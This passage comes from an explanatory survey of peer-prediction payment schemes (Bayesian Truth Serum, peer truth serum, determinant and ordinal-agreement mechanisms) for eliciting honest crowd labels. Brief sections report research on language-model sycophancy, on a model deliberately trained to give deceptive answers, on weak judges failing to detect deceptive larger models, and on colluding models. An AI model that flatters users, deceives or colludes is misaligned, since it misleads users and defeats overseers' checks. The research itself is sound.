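Here ln is the natural logarithm, a(k) is the actual share of workers who gave label k, and g(k) is the geometric mean of the shares that the workers predicted for it. (The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product.) In the second term, y(j) is the share that this worker predicted for label j, and the sum runs over all the labels. The requester chooses α, a positive number that sets how much the predictions count.

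The first term, the information score, is positive if the worker's label is more common than the group predicted. The second, the prediction score, is zero if the worker predicted the shares exactly and negative otherwise. It is a proper scoring rule, so honest predictions earn the most.

Suppose a large, honest crowd labels a contested comment from the running example. The 40% of raters who take offence predict that 40% will say "offensive", and the other 60% predict that 15% will. The geometric mean of these predictions is 0.40^0.4 × 0.15^0.6, or about 0.22.

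| Label | Actual share | Geometric mean of predictions | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Offensive" | 0.40 | 0.22 | +0.59 |
| "Fine" | 0.60 | 0.74 | −0.21 |

"Offensive" is the minority label, but it earns more because the crowd underestimated it. Output agreement would have favoured "fine".

A rater who saw nothing wrong could also have earned 0.59 by calling this comment offensive. But that rater doesn't know the comment is contested, and thinks it has a 62.5% chance of being plain. No honest rater calls a plain comment offensive, so the actual share of "offensive" labels would be zero and the logarithm would be minus infinity. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) describes Prelec's version for finite groups, which avoids zeros by adding one imaginary label of each kind to the count. With 100 raters, the share of "offensive" labels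 on a plain comment becomes 1%. Saying "offensive" then scores ln(0.01 / 0.15), or −2.71, and saying "fine" scores +0.15.

Averaged over both kinds of comment, the unoffended rater expects an information score of 0.02 for answering "fine" and −1.47 for answering "offensive", so the rater has no reason to switch.

### Why honest labels beat the forecast

Under a common prior, people who hold a view give a higher estimate of how common it is than people who don't. For example, an offended rater might expect 40% of the crowd to agree, and know that unoffended raters will predict less. The group's forecast combines both predictions, so the offended rater expects the share of "offensive" answers to exceed it. *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, 2017) found that workers' predictions leaned towards their own answers.

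This intuition still needs a proof, because another label might exceed its forecast by even more. The proof depends on how much the other raters would learn from a label if they believed it. A peer who saw nothing wrong thinks there is a 37.5% chance that the comment is contested. If this peer learned that someone else took offence, they would become certain that it was, so the probability would rise by a factor of 1 / 0.375, or 2.67. The actual share of "offensive" labels divided by this peer's prediction is also 2.67 (0.40 / 0.15). Bayes' rule guarantees that the two ratios match, provided that the signals are conditionally independent, meaning that among comments of the same kind, one rater's impression doesn't help predict another's.

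The information score is therefore the average, over all peers, of the logarithm of this factor. For "offensive", the score is 0.6 × ln 2.67 for the unoffended peers plus 0.4 × ln 1 for the offended ones, who were already certain. The total is again 0.59. In effect, BTS uses a logarithmic scoring rule to pay raters for improving their peers' beliefs about the comment. Because that rule is proper, a rater earns the most on average when peers' beliefs follow from the rater's true signal, and any other label would lead peers to update on false evidence.

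*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) shortens Prelec's proof by using mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Distorting a signal before reporting it can't increase the information it carries.

### What BTS assumes

Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium for very large groups. In smaller groups, chance and smoothing distort the shares. If only three raters label each comment in the running example, the imaginary labels make "offensive" seem so common that even unoffended raters do better by reporting it. Honesty is an equilibrium only with eleven or more raters per comment, far more than most requesters want to pay for. Witkowski and Parkes point out that requesters can't tell whether a group is large enough, because the minimum depends on the prior, which requesters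 don't know.

The raters must also share a prior. Suppose an offended rater thinks people exaggerate how easily others take offence. This rater expects 20% of labels to be "offensive" but expects the group to predict 30%. "Offensive" would then be less common than predicted, and the rater would do better to say "fine". Lehmann notes that respondents in public datasets often have very different priors. Requesters could test for this by checking whether workers who gave the same label also made the same predictions, but Lehmann found no study that reported doing so.

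A large pool of workers may reduce the problem. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies a related method to language models, allows participants' priors to differ as long as they are drawn independently from the same distribution. With enough participants, honesty is approximately the best strategy, because a lie designed around one individual's beliefs no longer earns a higher reward.

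BTS also assumes that raters learn about a comment only through their own reaction. But many people can tell that a remark will upset others even when it doesn't upset them. With 100 raters, an unoffended rater who is more than about 78% sure that a comment is contested earns more by calling it offensive. The labels would then partly reflect what raters think will offend other people.

### A version for three raters

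Witkowski and Parkes's robust BTS works with as few as three raters and asks them the same two questions. For each rater, the requester picks two others who labelled the same comment, a reference and a peer. The requester then forecasts the peer's label by taking the reference's prediction and adjusting it up or down depending on the rater's own label.

Let y be the share of "offensive" labels that the reference predicts, and let d be either y or 1 − y, whichever is smaller. The requester calculates a "shadow" forecast of

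y + d if the rater reports "offensive"

y − d if the rater reports "fine"

The requester then scores this forecast against the peer's actual label using the quadratic rule, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A forecast f scores 2f − f² if the peer says "offensive" and 1 − f² if the peer says "fine". The requester scores the rater's own prediction the same way and adds the two scores.

The adjustment is crude, but it doesn't have to produce an accurate forecast. Under the quadratic rule, a forecast loses the square of its distance from the rater's belief, so a rater wants whichever shadow forecast is closer to their own belief about the peer. The table shows the possible forecasts in the running example and what the rater would believe if they also knew the reference's reaction.

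| Reference's reaction and prediction | Shadow forecast for "offensive" | Shadow forecast for "fine" | Belief of an offended rater | Belief of an unoffended rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offended, predicts 40% | 80% | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| Not offended, predicts 15% | 30% | 0% | 40% | 11% |

In the bottom row, the honest label always gives the closer forecast. In the top row, both forecasts are equally far from the rater's belief, because the reference's offence already proves that the comment is contested. Witkowski and Parkes rule out such ties by assuming that every kind of item can produce either impression. In the example, honesty still earns more on average, since the reference may not be offended. By lying, an offended rater loses 0.09 points on average and an unoffended rater loses about 0.02.

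These differences are small compared with the total score. An honest rater averages 1.67 points per comment, and a worker who clicks "fine" without reading and always predicts 20% averages 1.64. To make the extra 13 seconds of reading worthwhile at $12 an hour, a point must be worth about $1.55, so an honest rater would earn nearly $2.60 per comment. The method of Miller and colleagues cost 42 cents. Subtracting a fixed sum from every payment would save little, because an honest rater can score as low as 0.28 points and would owe money if the sum were worth more than that.

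The original robust BTS handles only two labels. Lehmann notes that Radanovic and Faltings later extended it to more.

### Asking before the worker sees the comment

Witkowski and Parkes (2012), in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, let raters hold different beliefs and keep them private. Each rater predicts how likely another rater is to be offended by a comment, once before seeing it and once after. If the prediction rises from 20% to 40%, the requester concludes that the comment offended the rater, since being offended raises anyone's estimate that others will be too. A proper scoring rule then compares both predictions with the reaction inferred for another rater. The rater's own inferred reaction affects only other people's pay, so the rater gains nothing by distorting a prediction.

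The earlier prediction is essential because someone who predicts 34% after seeing a comment may have expected a higher figure and found the comment harmless, or expected a lower one and taken offence.

In a simpler version, the rater gives an ordinary label after seeing the comment, and the requester calculates

forecast = (1 − w) × earlier prediction + w × label

where "offensive" counts as 1 and "fine" as 0. In the running example, everyone initially predicts 20%. With w at 0.25, the forecast is 40% for "offensive" and 15% for "fine", exactly what Miller and colleagues would have calculated from a known prior. Other weights also work, but w must not be more than twice the difference that a rater's reaction makes to their prediction. That difference is 25 percentage points in the example, so w can be as high as 0.5. The requester needs a weight that suits every rater, and so must know the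 smallest difference that a reaction makes to anyone's prediction.

Both versions work with as few as two raters but are limited to two labels. Raters must make a prediction before they form their own opinion, so neither version can be used in opinion polls, where people have usually formed their opinion before the first question. A labelling site can easily ask for the prediction before showing a comment.

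Witkowski and Parkes suggest dropping the prediction when workers compare two options and have no reason to expect either to be more popular. If two AI responses appear in random order, for example, the earlier prediction would always be 50%. The formula then pays the same for every match, as output agreement does. Honesty is an equilibrium here because a worker who prefers one response expects more than half of the others to prefer it too.

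### Other equilibria

If everyone says "fine" and predicts that everyone will, everyone's BTS score is zero on every comment. In a large honest crowd, the information score averages 0.14 and the prediction score averages −0.14. The prediction score is weighted by α, so the total averages 0.14 × (1 − α). Unlike the method of Miller and colleagues, BTS therefore pays workers more when all are honest than when all say "fine", as long as α is below 1.

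However, if α is below 1, someone who controls every account could profit by always answering "fine" while predicting that only 1% of workers would do so. "Fine" would then be 100 times as common as predicted, so each account would earn ln 100, or about 4.6 points, for the answer and lose only α times that for the bad prediction. Independent workers would abandon this plan because each could earn more by predicting correctly, but a single owner would collect the total. Setting α to 1 prevents this because all the scores then add up to zero whatever the workers report, but it also means that honest raters as a group earn no more than a crowd that never reads the comments.

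BTS also can't distinguish honesty from a complete reversal, in which offended raters say "fine", unoffended raters say "offensive", and everyone adjusts their predictions to match. Strangers are unlikely to settle on such a strategy, and Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, set such reversals aside as unnatural. Their Disagreement Mechanism asks the same two questions as BTS and works in small groups. Apart from these reversals, it pays more for honesty than for any other equilibrium in which all workers follow the same strategy.

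Robust BTS is more vulnerable to raters all giving the same answer. If they all say "fine" and predict no "offensive" labels, each earns 2 points, the highest possible score, compared with 1.67 for honesty. For groups of four or more, Witkowski and Parkes propose that the requester set a fixed budget, pay all but one randomly chosen rater by score, and give the excluded rater the remaining money. The group then earns the same total whatever it reports, so no other equilibrium pays more than honesty.

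### Two answers and a formula

Asking for predictions at least doubles the number of answers per comment, and on a five-point offensiveness scale, workers would have to predict the share of others who choose each point. If reading and labelling a comment take 15 seconds and a prediction takes another 10, the labour cost at $12 an hour rises from 5 cents a comment to more than 8. When there are only two labels, Witkowski and Parkes suggest asking for predictions on a scale from 0 to 10, which workers know from rating sites, instead of as percentages.

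The formula is hard to explain to workers, and workers who don't understand it can't respond to its incentives. According to Lehmann, Prelec suggested leaving it out and telling respondents only that honesty will earn them the most. Lehmann objects that this claim may be untrue, because it holds only if everyone else is honest and the other assumptions are correct. A worker who discovers that the claim is untrue may stop trusting the requester.

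Some later schemes are easier to explain. In a Bayesian market, which Lehmann attributes to Baillon, workers bet on how many others will answer yes. Each worker buys an asset or bets against it at a price the requester sets. The asset pays one cent for each percent of workers who buy it. Suppose the price is 27.5 cents. In the running example, an offended rater expects the asset to pay 40 cents and buys it, while an unoffended rater expects 15 cents and bets against it. Workers need only decide whether the price is too low, but the requester has to choose a price between the two estimates, and the method handles only yes-or-no questions.

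Choice-matching, by Cvitanić and co-authors, keeps the two questions but replaces the logarithms with a simpler idea. Workers earn money for the accuracy of their own prediction and for the average accuracy of everyone who chose the same label. An offended rater who believes 40% is the correct prediction will want to join the group that predicts 40%, and can join it by answering honestly. Lehmann considers choice-matching more intuitive than BTS but no less complex in structure.

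### BTS as a training reward

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, use BTS to train language models not to change their answers to please the user. After a user has stated an opinion, they sample 64 responses from a model to the same true-or-false question and treat each as a separate respondent. Each response includes an answer and a prediction, and its BTS score is the training reward, so training doesn't require knowing the correct answers. For SmolLM3-3B, a small model, the share of answers that changed when the user gave an opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%. On the same test, only one of four other small models showed a statistically significant improvement. Robust BTS produced no significant improvement, despite its stronger guarantee for small groups. Rewarding only the predictions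 worked nearly as well as the full score, which the theory doesn't explain, since the prediction score doesn't depend on the response's own answer. Mytsyk and colleagues ran each experiment once, and their method used about 80 times as much computing power as two methods that train on correct answers.

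## Scoring agreement across many tasks

A requester usually has hundreds or thousands of similar comments to label. The labels on the whole batch provide most of the information that Miller and colleagues' method requires in advance and Prelec's method asks workers for. If 20% of the labels are "offensive", the requester has an estimate of how often raters form that impression. If two workers agree more often about the same comment than about two different comments, the gap shows how strongly one worker's impression predicts another's. Researchers call payment schemes that use a batch in this way multi-task mechanisms. In these schemes, workers give one label per comment and make no forecasts.

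These schemes assume that the comments look alike to a worker who hasn't read them yet. In the running example, each comment is equally likely to be plain or contested, independently of the rest. Most of the schemes don't require workers to know these proportions or agree about them. But a scheme takes its statistics from the labels in the batch, so it also has to work when those labels may come from workers who are lying or shirking.

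### Paying more for rare labels

Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017), in *Peer Truth Serum*, change output agreement in one respect. A worker still earns money only by matching a peer, but a match on label x pays

1 / R(x)

where R(x) is that label's share of all the labels. In the running example, a match on "offensive" pays 1 / 0.20 = 5 points and a match on "fine" pays 1 / 0.80 = 1.25. An offended rater who expects honest peers has a 40% chance of a match by saying "offensive", worth 2.0 on average, and a 60% chance by saying "fine", worth 0.75. A rater who saw nothing wrong expects 1.06 from "fine" and 0.75 from "offensive". Both do best by being honest, and honest raters average 1.25 points a comment.

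The payment for "offensive" is four times the payment for "fine", the same ratio as in the cheapest one-peer rule for the running example. The cost is therefore also the same, about 22 cents a comment if the requester never charges workers for bad scores. Unlike with the one-peer rule, the requester can find this ratio by counting labels.

A label's expected pay is the probability that a peer reports it, given the worker's own impression, divided by how common the label is overall. Honesty therefore pays best if a worker's impression raises the probability that a peer shares it by a larger factor than it raises the probability of any other impression. Faltings and colleagues call such beliefs self-predicting. Unlike output agreement, the scheme doesn't require the worker's own impression to be the peer's most likely one. Under the self-predicting condition, workers can also change their beliefs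 by different amounts after seeing the same thing, whereas Miller and colleagues' method requires the requester to calculate the change correctly for everyone.

The source of R(x) matters a great deal. Faltings and colleagues consider workers who report on one thing over time, such as air pollution in a city, while the requester publishes a running tally of past reports. Workers then know R(x) before they report, and their own reports can't change it. The table shows what raters in the running example would earn per comment if the requester either fixed the shares at 20% and 80% beforehand or took them from the batch itself.

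| What all the raters do | Shares fixed beforehand | Shares taken from the batch |
|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Say "fine" without reading | 1.25 | 1 |
| Say "offensive" without reading | 5 | 1 |

If the shares are fixed, raters can earn four times as much as honest ones by calling everything offensive. If the shares are calculated from the batch, a label that everybody uses has a share of 100%, so matching on it pays only 1 point. Choosing labels at random doesn't help either. If everyone picks label x with probability R(x), two raters match on it with probability R(x)² and earn 1 / R(x) when they do, so their average payment over all the labels is 1 point. The batch must be large enough that a worker's own labels hardly affect the shares. According to Shnayder and colleagues, Radanovic and co-authors showed in 2016 that, with enough workers to estimate these statistics,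 honesty can be the best-paid equilibrium even if each worker labels only one item.

Taking each label's share from the batch also protects honest workers from shirkers. Suppose 40% of workers click "fine" without reading. An offended rater's chance of matching on "offensive" drops from 40% to 24%, which was enough to make lying pay under Miller and colleagues' method. But the overall share of "offensive" labels also drops, from 20% to 12%, so the offended rater still earns 2.0 on average for saying "offensive", compared with 0.86 for "fine".

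A published tally partly corrects itself. In the running example, honesty is an equilibrium as long as the tally's share of "offensive" labels is between 15% and 40%. If the share starts at 50%, offended raters earn more by saying "fine", and their false labels lower that share until honesty can pay again.

Kamble, Marn and colleagues (2016), in *Truth Serums for Massively Crowdsourced Evaluation Tasks*, propose a similar scheme. The requester calculates a "popularity index" for each label from many similar tasks, and a match pays an amount inversely proportional to the label's index. Honesty is a strict equilibrium even if workers have no idea how common each label is or badly misjudge their own ability. Kamble and colleagues think earlier schemes are little used partly because workers can't understand them. The rule that a match on an unusual answer pays more is much easier to explain.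 The main version assumes that all raters judge alike. A separate version drops this assumption but works only for two labels.

### Subtracting agreement that needs no reading

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, keep the same payment for every match but subtract the agreement that two workers would reach anyway. The requester secretly picks one comment that both workers labelled, and pays 1 point if their labels match. The requester then takes one worker's label on a different comment and the other worker's label on a third, and deducts 1 point if those match. The expected score is

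agreement on the same comment − agreement on different comments

Honest raters in the running example agree on the same comment 76% of the time. On two unrelated comments, their labels match 68% of the time (0.20² for "offensive" plus 0.80² for "fine"). Their average score is the difference, 0.76 − 0.68 = 0.08. Workers who say "fine" to everything always agree in both comparisons, so they score zero.

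A requester can reduce the role of luck by using every possible comparison. Kong, Ma and Wu (2019), in *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust*, write the score for two workers who both label N items as

(1/N) Σ [aᵢ = bᵢ] − (1/(N(N − 1))) Σ [aᵢ = bⱼ]

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the two workers' labels on item i, each bracket is 1 if the labels match and 0 otherwise, and the second sum runs over all pairs of different items. Suppose two workers both call the same one of four comments offensive and the other three fine. They agree on all four comments, and 6 of the 12 cross-comparisons match, so each scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If both had called all four fine, each would score 1 − 1 = 0.

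A worker's expected payment for using a label is the probability that a peer gives it to the same comment, minus the probability that a peer gives it to a random comment. An offended rater expects 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 for "offensive" and 0.60 − 0.80 = −0.20 for "fine". A rater who saw nothing wrong expects 0.05 for "fine" and −0.05 for "offensive". The peer truth serum divides the first probability by the second instead of subtracting.

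Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that, under their payment rule, making a full effort and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays more. The proof covers workers who randomize, who differ in ability, or who use a different strategy for each task. Shnayder and colleagues call the rule strongly truthful, because only workers who always swap the two labels can earn as much as honest ones. The rule needs only two workers and three tasks.

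Dasgupta and Ghosh designed the rule for judgements with a hidden correct answer, such as whether an image contains adult content, and they assume that a worker who makes an effort is right at least half the time. Questions about offence have no correct answer, but the arithmetic above still holds as long as one rater being offended makes it more likely that another is too.

The rule can also work with very few trusted workers. If there is any chance that each task has a worker who will report it honestly and with better than even accuracy, then full effort and honesty is essentially the only equilibrium, even if the requester doesn't know who the trusted workers are. Under Miller and colleagues' method, more than 69% of the comparisons in the running example had to use trusted reports. Under this rule, one trusted label in a hundred would give an offended rater an incentive to say so in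 a crowd that always says "fine". But that incentive would be a hundred times weaker than in an honest crowd, so the requester would have to pay a hundred times as much per point for it to outweigh the effort of reading.

In an honest crowd, a point must be worth about 54 cents to make up for the 13 seconds it takes to read a comment. Honest raters then earn an average of $4.33 from a batch of 100 comments, which equals the value of their reading time. The requester doesn't have to pay much more, because blind clicking earns nothing. But with a single peer, an honest rater's bonus would typically be up to $2 above or below the average, and an unlucky worker's bonus can be negative, so the requester has to add a fixed fee.

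### More than two labels

Subtracting chance agreement can fail to reward honesty when some labels resemble one another. Suppose raters choose among "fine", "mildly offensive" and "very offensive", which make up 80%, 15% and 5% of honest labels. A rater who finds a comment very offensive expects 12% of peers to say the same, 28% to call it mildly offensive and 60% to call it fine. Saying "very offensive" earns 0.12 − 0.05 = 0.07 on average, but saying "mildly offensive" earns 0.28 − 0.15 = 0.13, so the rater earns more by choosing the milder label.

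Shnayder and colleagues show that the simple extension of Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule is strongly truthful if the labels are "categorical", meaning that when a worker has one impression, a peer is less likely to have any other. This may hold for "dog", "cat" and "beaver", but probably not for "joyful" and "happy". They found that it did not hold for the grades students gave one another on a large online course platform.

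Their solution, called Correlated Agreement, counts labels as agreeing if they occur together more often than chance would predict. For each pair of labels i and j, the requester needs to know whether

Δ(i, j) = P(i, j) − P(i) P(j)

is positive, where P(i, j) is the probability that one rater sees i and the other sees j on the same item. The scoring then follows Dasgupta and Ghosh. A worker earns 1 point if the two labels on a shared item count as agreeing, and loses 1 point if the two labels on different items do. With only two labels, as in the original running example, Δ is 0.04 for the two matching pairs and −0.04 for the two others, so nothing changes, and honest raters still average 0.08.

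On the three-label scale, "mildly offensive" and "very offensive" count as agreeing. A rater who finds a comment very offensive earns 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 by choosing either label and loses 0.20 by choosing "fine".

Honest workers collect every positive value of Δ and none of the negative ones, so any other strategy can at best match their total. For workers who don't read the tasks, the positive and negative values cancel out, because each row of Δ adds up to zero.

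Under this guarantee, which Shnayder and colleagues call informed truthfulness, no combination of strategies pays more than honesty, and any strategy that ignores the items pays strictly less. It is weaker than strong truthfulness because some dishonest strategies that require reading may pay as much as honesty. On the three-label scale, the requester can expect workers to read the comments and separate offensive ones from harmless ones, but workers earn nothing extra for separating mild offence from severe.

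The requester needs to know only which values of Δ are positive, not their sizes. With many tasks, the requester can estimate this from the workers' own reports, and the guarantee then holds approximately.

### Paying for information

All of these schemes pay workers for reports that reveal something about another worker's reports. Kong and Schoenebeck turned this into a general principle, which is to pay each worker the mutual information between their reports and a peer's. The usual measure, due to Claude Shannon, is

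I = Σ P(x, y) ln( P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) )

where P(x, y) is the probability that the worker reports x and the peer reports y on the same item, and the sum runs over all pairs of labels. It is zero if the two workers' reports are unrelated, as they are if either of them doesn't read.

As in the short proof of Prelec's result, a distorted report can't reveal more about the peer than the rater's original impression did (the data processing inequality). In the running example, honest raters' labels share 0.028 units of information per comment. If one rater replaces half of their labels with coin flips, the figure falls to 0.005.

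The inequality holds whether or not the peer is honest, so a worker paid in this way never gains by misreporting. But the requester doesn't know the probabilities in the formula, and estimating them from a few labels favours shirkers, because the estimated information can be positive but never negative. Two workers who flip coins for ten comments will usually agree a little more or less often than chance predicts, and they would be paid either way.

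*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* applies the principle to language models and gets the probabilities from another model instead of a batch of tasks. A small "expert" model predicts one model's answer to a question, first without seeing a second model's answer and then with it. The second model's score is the resulting increase in the logarithm of the probability that the expert gives to the first model's actual answer. In one experiment, the researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This restored most of the accuracy it had lost, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of a model that judged the answers directly worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. In separate tests, direct judges were worse than random guessing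 at telling honest models from deceptive ones 5 to 20 times their size, while the predictability scores still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold. The scoring didn't use the correct answers, but every question had one, so the results don't show that the method would draw out honest opinions. The theorems also don't cover models that collude.

### Kong's determinant scheme

In *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, Kong (2019) avoids estimating probabilities by replacing Shannon's measure with a determinant. For two labels, the determinant of the table of joint answers is the product of the two entries where the workers agree minus the product of the two where they disagree. In the running example it is

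0.08 × 0.68 − 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.04

If the workers' reports are unrelated, each entry is its row total times its column total, and the determinant is zero.

If one worker replaces half of their labels with coin flips, the entries where the two agree become 0.09 and 0.54, and the others become 0.26 and 0.11. The determinant falls to 0.09 × 0.54 − 0.26 × 0.11 = 0.02. It always shrinks in this way, because misreporting multiplies the table by a matrix T that contains the probability of reporting each label after each impression, and

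new determinant = det(T) × old determinant

The determinant of such a matrix is between −1 and 1, and reaches those limits only if the worker reports honestly or consistently swaps labels. It is 0.5 for a worker who reports honestly half the time and flips a coin the other half.

To turn this into a payment, the requester divides the tasks into two groups. For each group, the requester fills in a table with the number of times each pair of labels occurred, then multiplies the determinants of the two tables:

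payment = det(M₁) × det(M₂)

Kong proves that the average payment is proportional to the square of the true determinant, so the coin flips in the example would cut a worker's average pay to a quarter. Using two groups matters because multiplying their separate estimates gives the square without systematic error, whereas squaring a single estimate would reward chance patterns.

Multiplying the two determinants also cancels a shared negative sign. If a peer reverses every label, the determinant becomes −0.04. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, a worker who knew about the reversal would earn more by reversing their own labels too. In Kong's scheme, both tables tend to have negative determinants, so their product is positive and an honest worker earns as much as they would with an honest peer.

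Kong calls a scheme dominantly truthful if honesty maximizes a worker's expected pay whatever strategies the others use. Honesty must also pay strictly more than any other strategy, apart from swapping labels, if the worker believes that at least one peer with related impressions will be honest. The determinant scheme meets this standard and is also informed-truthful. It works without knowledge of the prior, but it needs two workers and at least twice as many tasks as labels, which means four tasks for a yes-or-no question and ten for a five-point scale. Even a dominantly truthful scheme can't make a worker read the tasks if nobody else does, because the average payment is then zero whatever the worker reports, and shirking saves effort.

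Four tasks are enough for the proof but impractical for paying people. With two comments in each group, a table has a nonzero determinant only if each worker gives the two comments different labels. Honest raters in the running example would receive nothing in 98% of batches. To make reading the comments worthwhile on average, the requester would have to pay workers $27 in about 1.3% of batches and charge them $27 in about 0.6%. Larger batches help, but slowly. With 100 comments and one peer, roughly one honest worker in ten would still score below zero, compared with about one in a hundred under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule.

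Kong assumes that workers apply the same rule to every task, but someone who sees the whole batch might let one answer depend on another, for example to avoid calling every comment fine. Frongillo (2026) proves in *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* that honesty is still a best response when workers can do this, as long as their peers treat each task alike. The incentive is sometimes very weak, though. If a rater has the same impression of both comments in a group of two, the expected payment is zero whatever they report. In the running example with four comments, 90% of raters have the same impression of both comments in at least one group, so they lose nothing by answering at random.

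The stronger guarantees fail if the peers don't treat all tasks alike. If two workers see four comments in the same order and both answer "offensive, fine, offensive, fine" without reading, they earn 1 point every time, while honest raters in the running example average 0.0064. Kong's instructions include giving each worker the tasks in a separate random order, so that workers can't coordinate their answers by position in the list.

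### How many tasks are necessary

If a payment depends on a fixed number of tasks, d, each task contributes one pair of labels, so the average payment is a sum of terms that each multiply at most d probabilities from the table of joint answers. The average therefore cannot equal Shannon's mutual information, which contains a logarithm. Conversely, *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) shows that any information measure that is such a sum leads to a dominantly truthful scheme that needs only d tasks, because the requester can estimate each probability in a term from a different task.

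*Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to find the minimum number of tasks. It requires that misreporting by either worker never raise the average payment and that unrelated reports earn zero on average. With two labels, reports are unrelated exactly when the determinant is zero, so the average payment must contain the determinant as a factor. The average payment also can't be negative, since a worker could then raise it to zero by clicking blindly. But the determinant can be positive or negative, so it must appear as a factor at least twice. Each term in its square is a product of four probabilities, so the payment needs at least four tasks.

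With three or fewer tasks, the only rule that meets the requirements pays zero on average for everything. With two labels and four or five tasks, the squared determinant is the only possible measure, apart from changes of scale. With two labels and six tasks, there are others. Dasgupta and Ghosh need only three tasks because they assume that raters' impressions are positively related, while these results apply to rules that must work however the impressions are related.

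Aznag and colleagues also found the lowest-variance way to pay the squared determinant. With four comments, a worker earns 8/3 points if they use each label twice and the peer's answers all match theirs or are all the opposite. They lose 4/3 points if each of the four possible pairs of labels occurs once. Otherwise they get nothing. In the running example, this reduces the variance of the payment by 44% compared with Kong's two groups, but about 96% of honest batches still get no payment. The requester can stop early if the first three comments all produce the same pair of labels, because the payment will then be zero whatever the fourth produces.

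*Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (Kong, 2026) extends the result to longer scales. If both workers choose from n labels, 2n tasks are necessary as well as sufficient. If one worker rates on a five-star scale and the other answers yes or no, any rule that meets the requirements with a fixed number of tasks must pay the five-star rater zero on average.

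Kong also proves that rules of this kind can't reward every kind of related impression once there are three or more labels. Suppose the requester in the running example divides "offensive" into "mildly" and "very offensive", but comments still come in only two kinds, plain and contested. Two kinds of comment aren't enough to give a three-by-three table a nonzero determinant, so honest raters would earn nothing on average, even though their impressions are related. A five-point scale would need at least five kinds of comment that produce different patterns of answers. This is a serious drawback for detailed scales because a requester can't easily tell whether a batch is varied enough.

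A requester can avoid these limits by accepting a weaker guarantee. Kong describes a rule that needs only four tasks, however many labels the scale has, but it protects only against workers who swap labels, answer without regard to the task, or mix the two.

Aznag and colleagues let the number of tasks vary. In their rule, a worker labels one comment and then continues until they use the same label again. They earn 1 point if the peer gave the first and last comments matching labels, and lose 1 point if the peer gave the first two comments matching labels. With two labels, this takes three comments on average. Honest raters in the running example earn 0.02 points on average, which is how much better the quadratic rule scores a forecast based on the rater's label than one based only on overall frequencies. The requester therefore gets an incentive like Miller and colleagues' without knowing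 the prior, and the rule can reward any related impressions, however many labels there are. Aznag and colleagues also offer a faster version, but its payment grows with the number of comments a worker labels before repeating the first label, so a worker willing to keep going can earn more by avoiding that label.

### Rankings

If workers compare items instead of labelling each one, a requester may be able to go back to paying workers simply for agreeing. When two AI responses appear in random order, for example, neither is the favourite in advance, so a worker who prefers one will usually expect a peer to prefer it too. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to whole rankings.

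Their scheme treats a ranking as a set of comparisons between pairs of items. For each pair, a worker earns 1 point if a peer put the two items in the same order and loses 1 point if the peer reversed them. Suppose a worker ranks three responses A, B, C and a peer ranks them A, C, B. Both put A above B and A above C, but they disagree about B and C, so the worker scores 2 − 1 = 1.

Chen and colleagues assume that the items look interchangeable before anyone examines them, and that each worker sees a noisy version of one underlying order. For any two items, the noise must be more likely to preserve their true order than to reverse it. Several standard statistical models of rankings satisfy this condition. Workers can differ in accuracy, and their impressions can be much more detailed than the ranking conveys. Allowing this extra detail is an advantage over schemes such as Kong's, which generally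 lose their guarantee when workers reduce a detailed impression to a few labels.

If the others are honest, an honest worker is at least as likely as a dishonest one to reach any given score. This is stronger than a guarantee of a higher average score, because it also covers people who dislike risk or care only about passing the threshold for a bonus. The proof starts with any false ranking and swaps neighbouring items that are in the wrong order according to the worker's own impressions, until the ranking is honest. Each swap changes only one comparison and makes high scores more likely.

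Workers could still collude by all submitting the same ranking, such as the order the items appear in on screen. They would then agree on every pair and earn the maximum. Chen and colleagues would prevent this by shuffling the items separately for each worker and, for AI responses, also rewording them. If workers have no shared way to identify the items, honesty pays more than any other combination of strategies except everyone reversing their entire ranking, which pays the same.

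The method also works for simpler reports, such as a list of the three best items or a division into tiers, provided the requester fixes the size of each tier. It therefore suits choosing between AI responses better than deciding whether comments are offensive. A requester could ask workers to rank ten comments from least to most offensive, but the ranking wouldn't show how many of them caused offence. The main proofs also assume that a worker never finds two items equally good or bad. In the running example, raters see nothing wrong with 80% of comments, so they would have to order most of the ten arbitrarily.

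## Whether the payments make people more honest

Even if honesty pays best in theory, workers may not understand the payments, trust them or care about a few cents. Researchers have tested several of these schemes on people, but the results are hard to compare because the experiments measured different things. Researchers can measure honesty if they give each participant the information to report, or if they know how often honest people would give each answer. If the question has a correct answer, such as the number of cameras in a photograph, they can measure accuracy, which also depends on skill and effort. When people give opinions, researchers usually see only that one group answered differently from another, and have to guess which group was more honest.

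### The candy game

Gao and colleagues recruited Mechanical Turk workers for a game about Halloween. The players are children visiting a house that is equally likely to be one of two types. In one type, 20% of the sweets are M&M's, and in the other, 70% are. The rest are gummy bears. Each child secretly receives one sweet. A clown then asks all the children which kind they got, and pays each child according to their own answer and the others' answers. The sweet is the player's signal and the answer is the report. A player with gummy bears should think there is a 34% chance that another player got M&M's, and a player with M&M's should think there is a 59% chance.

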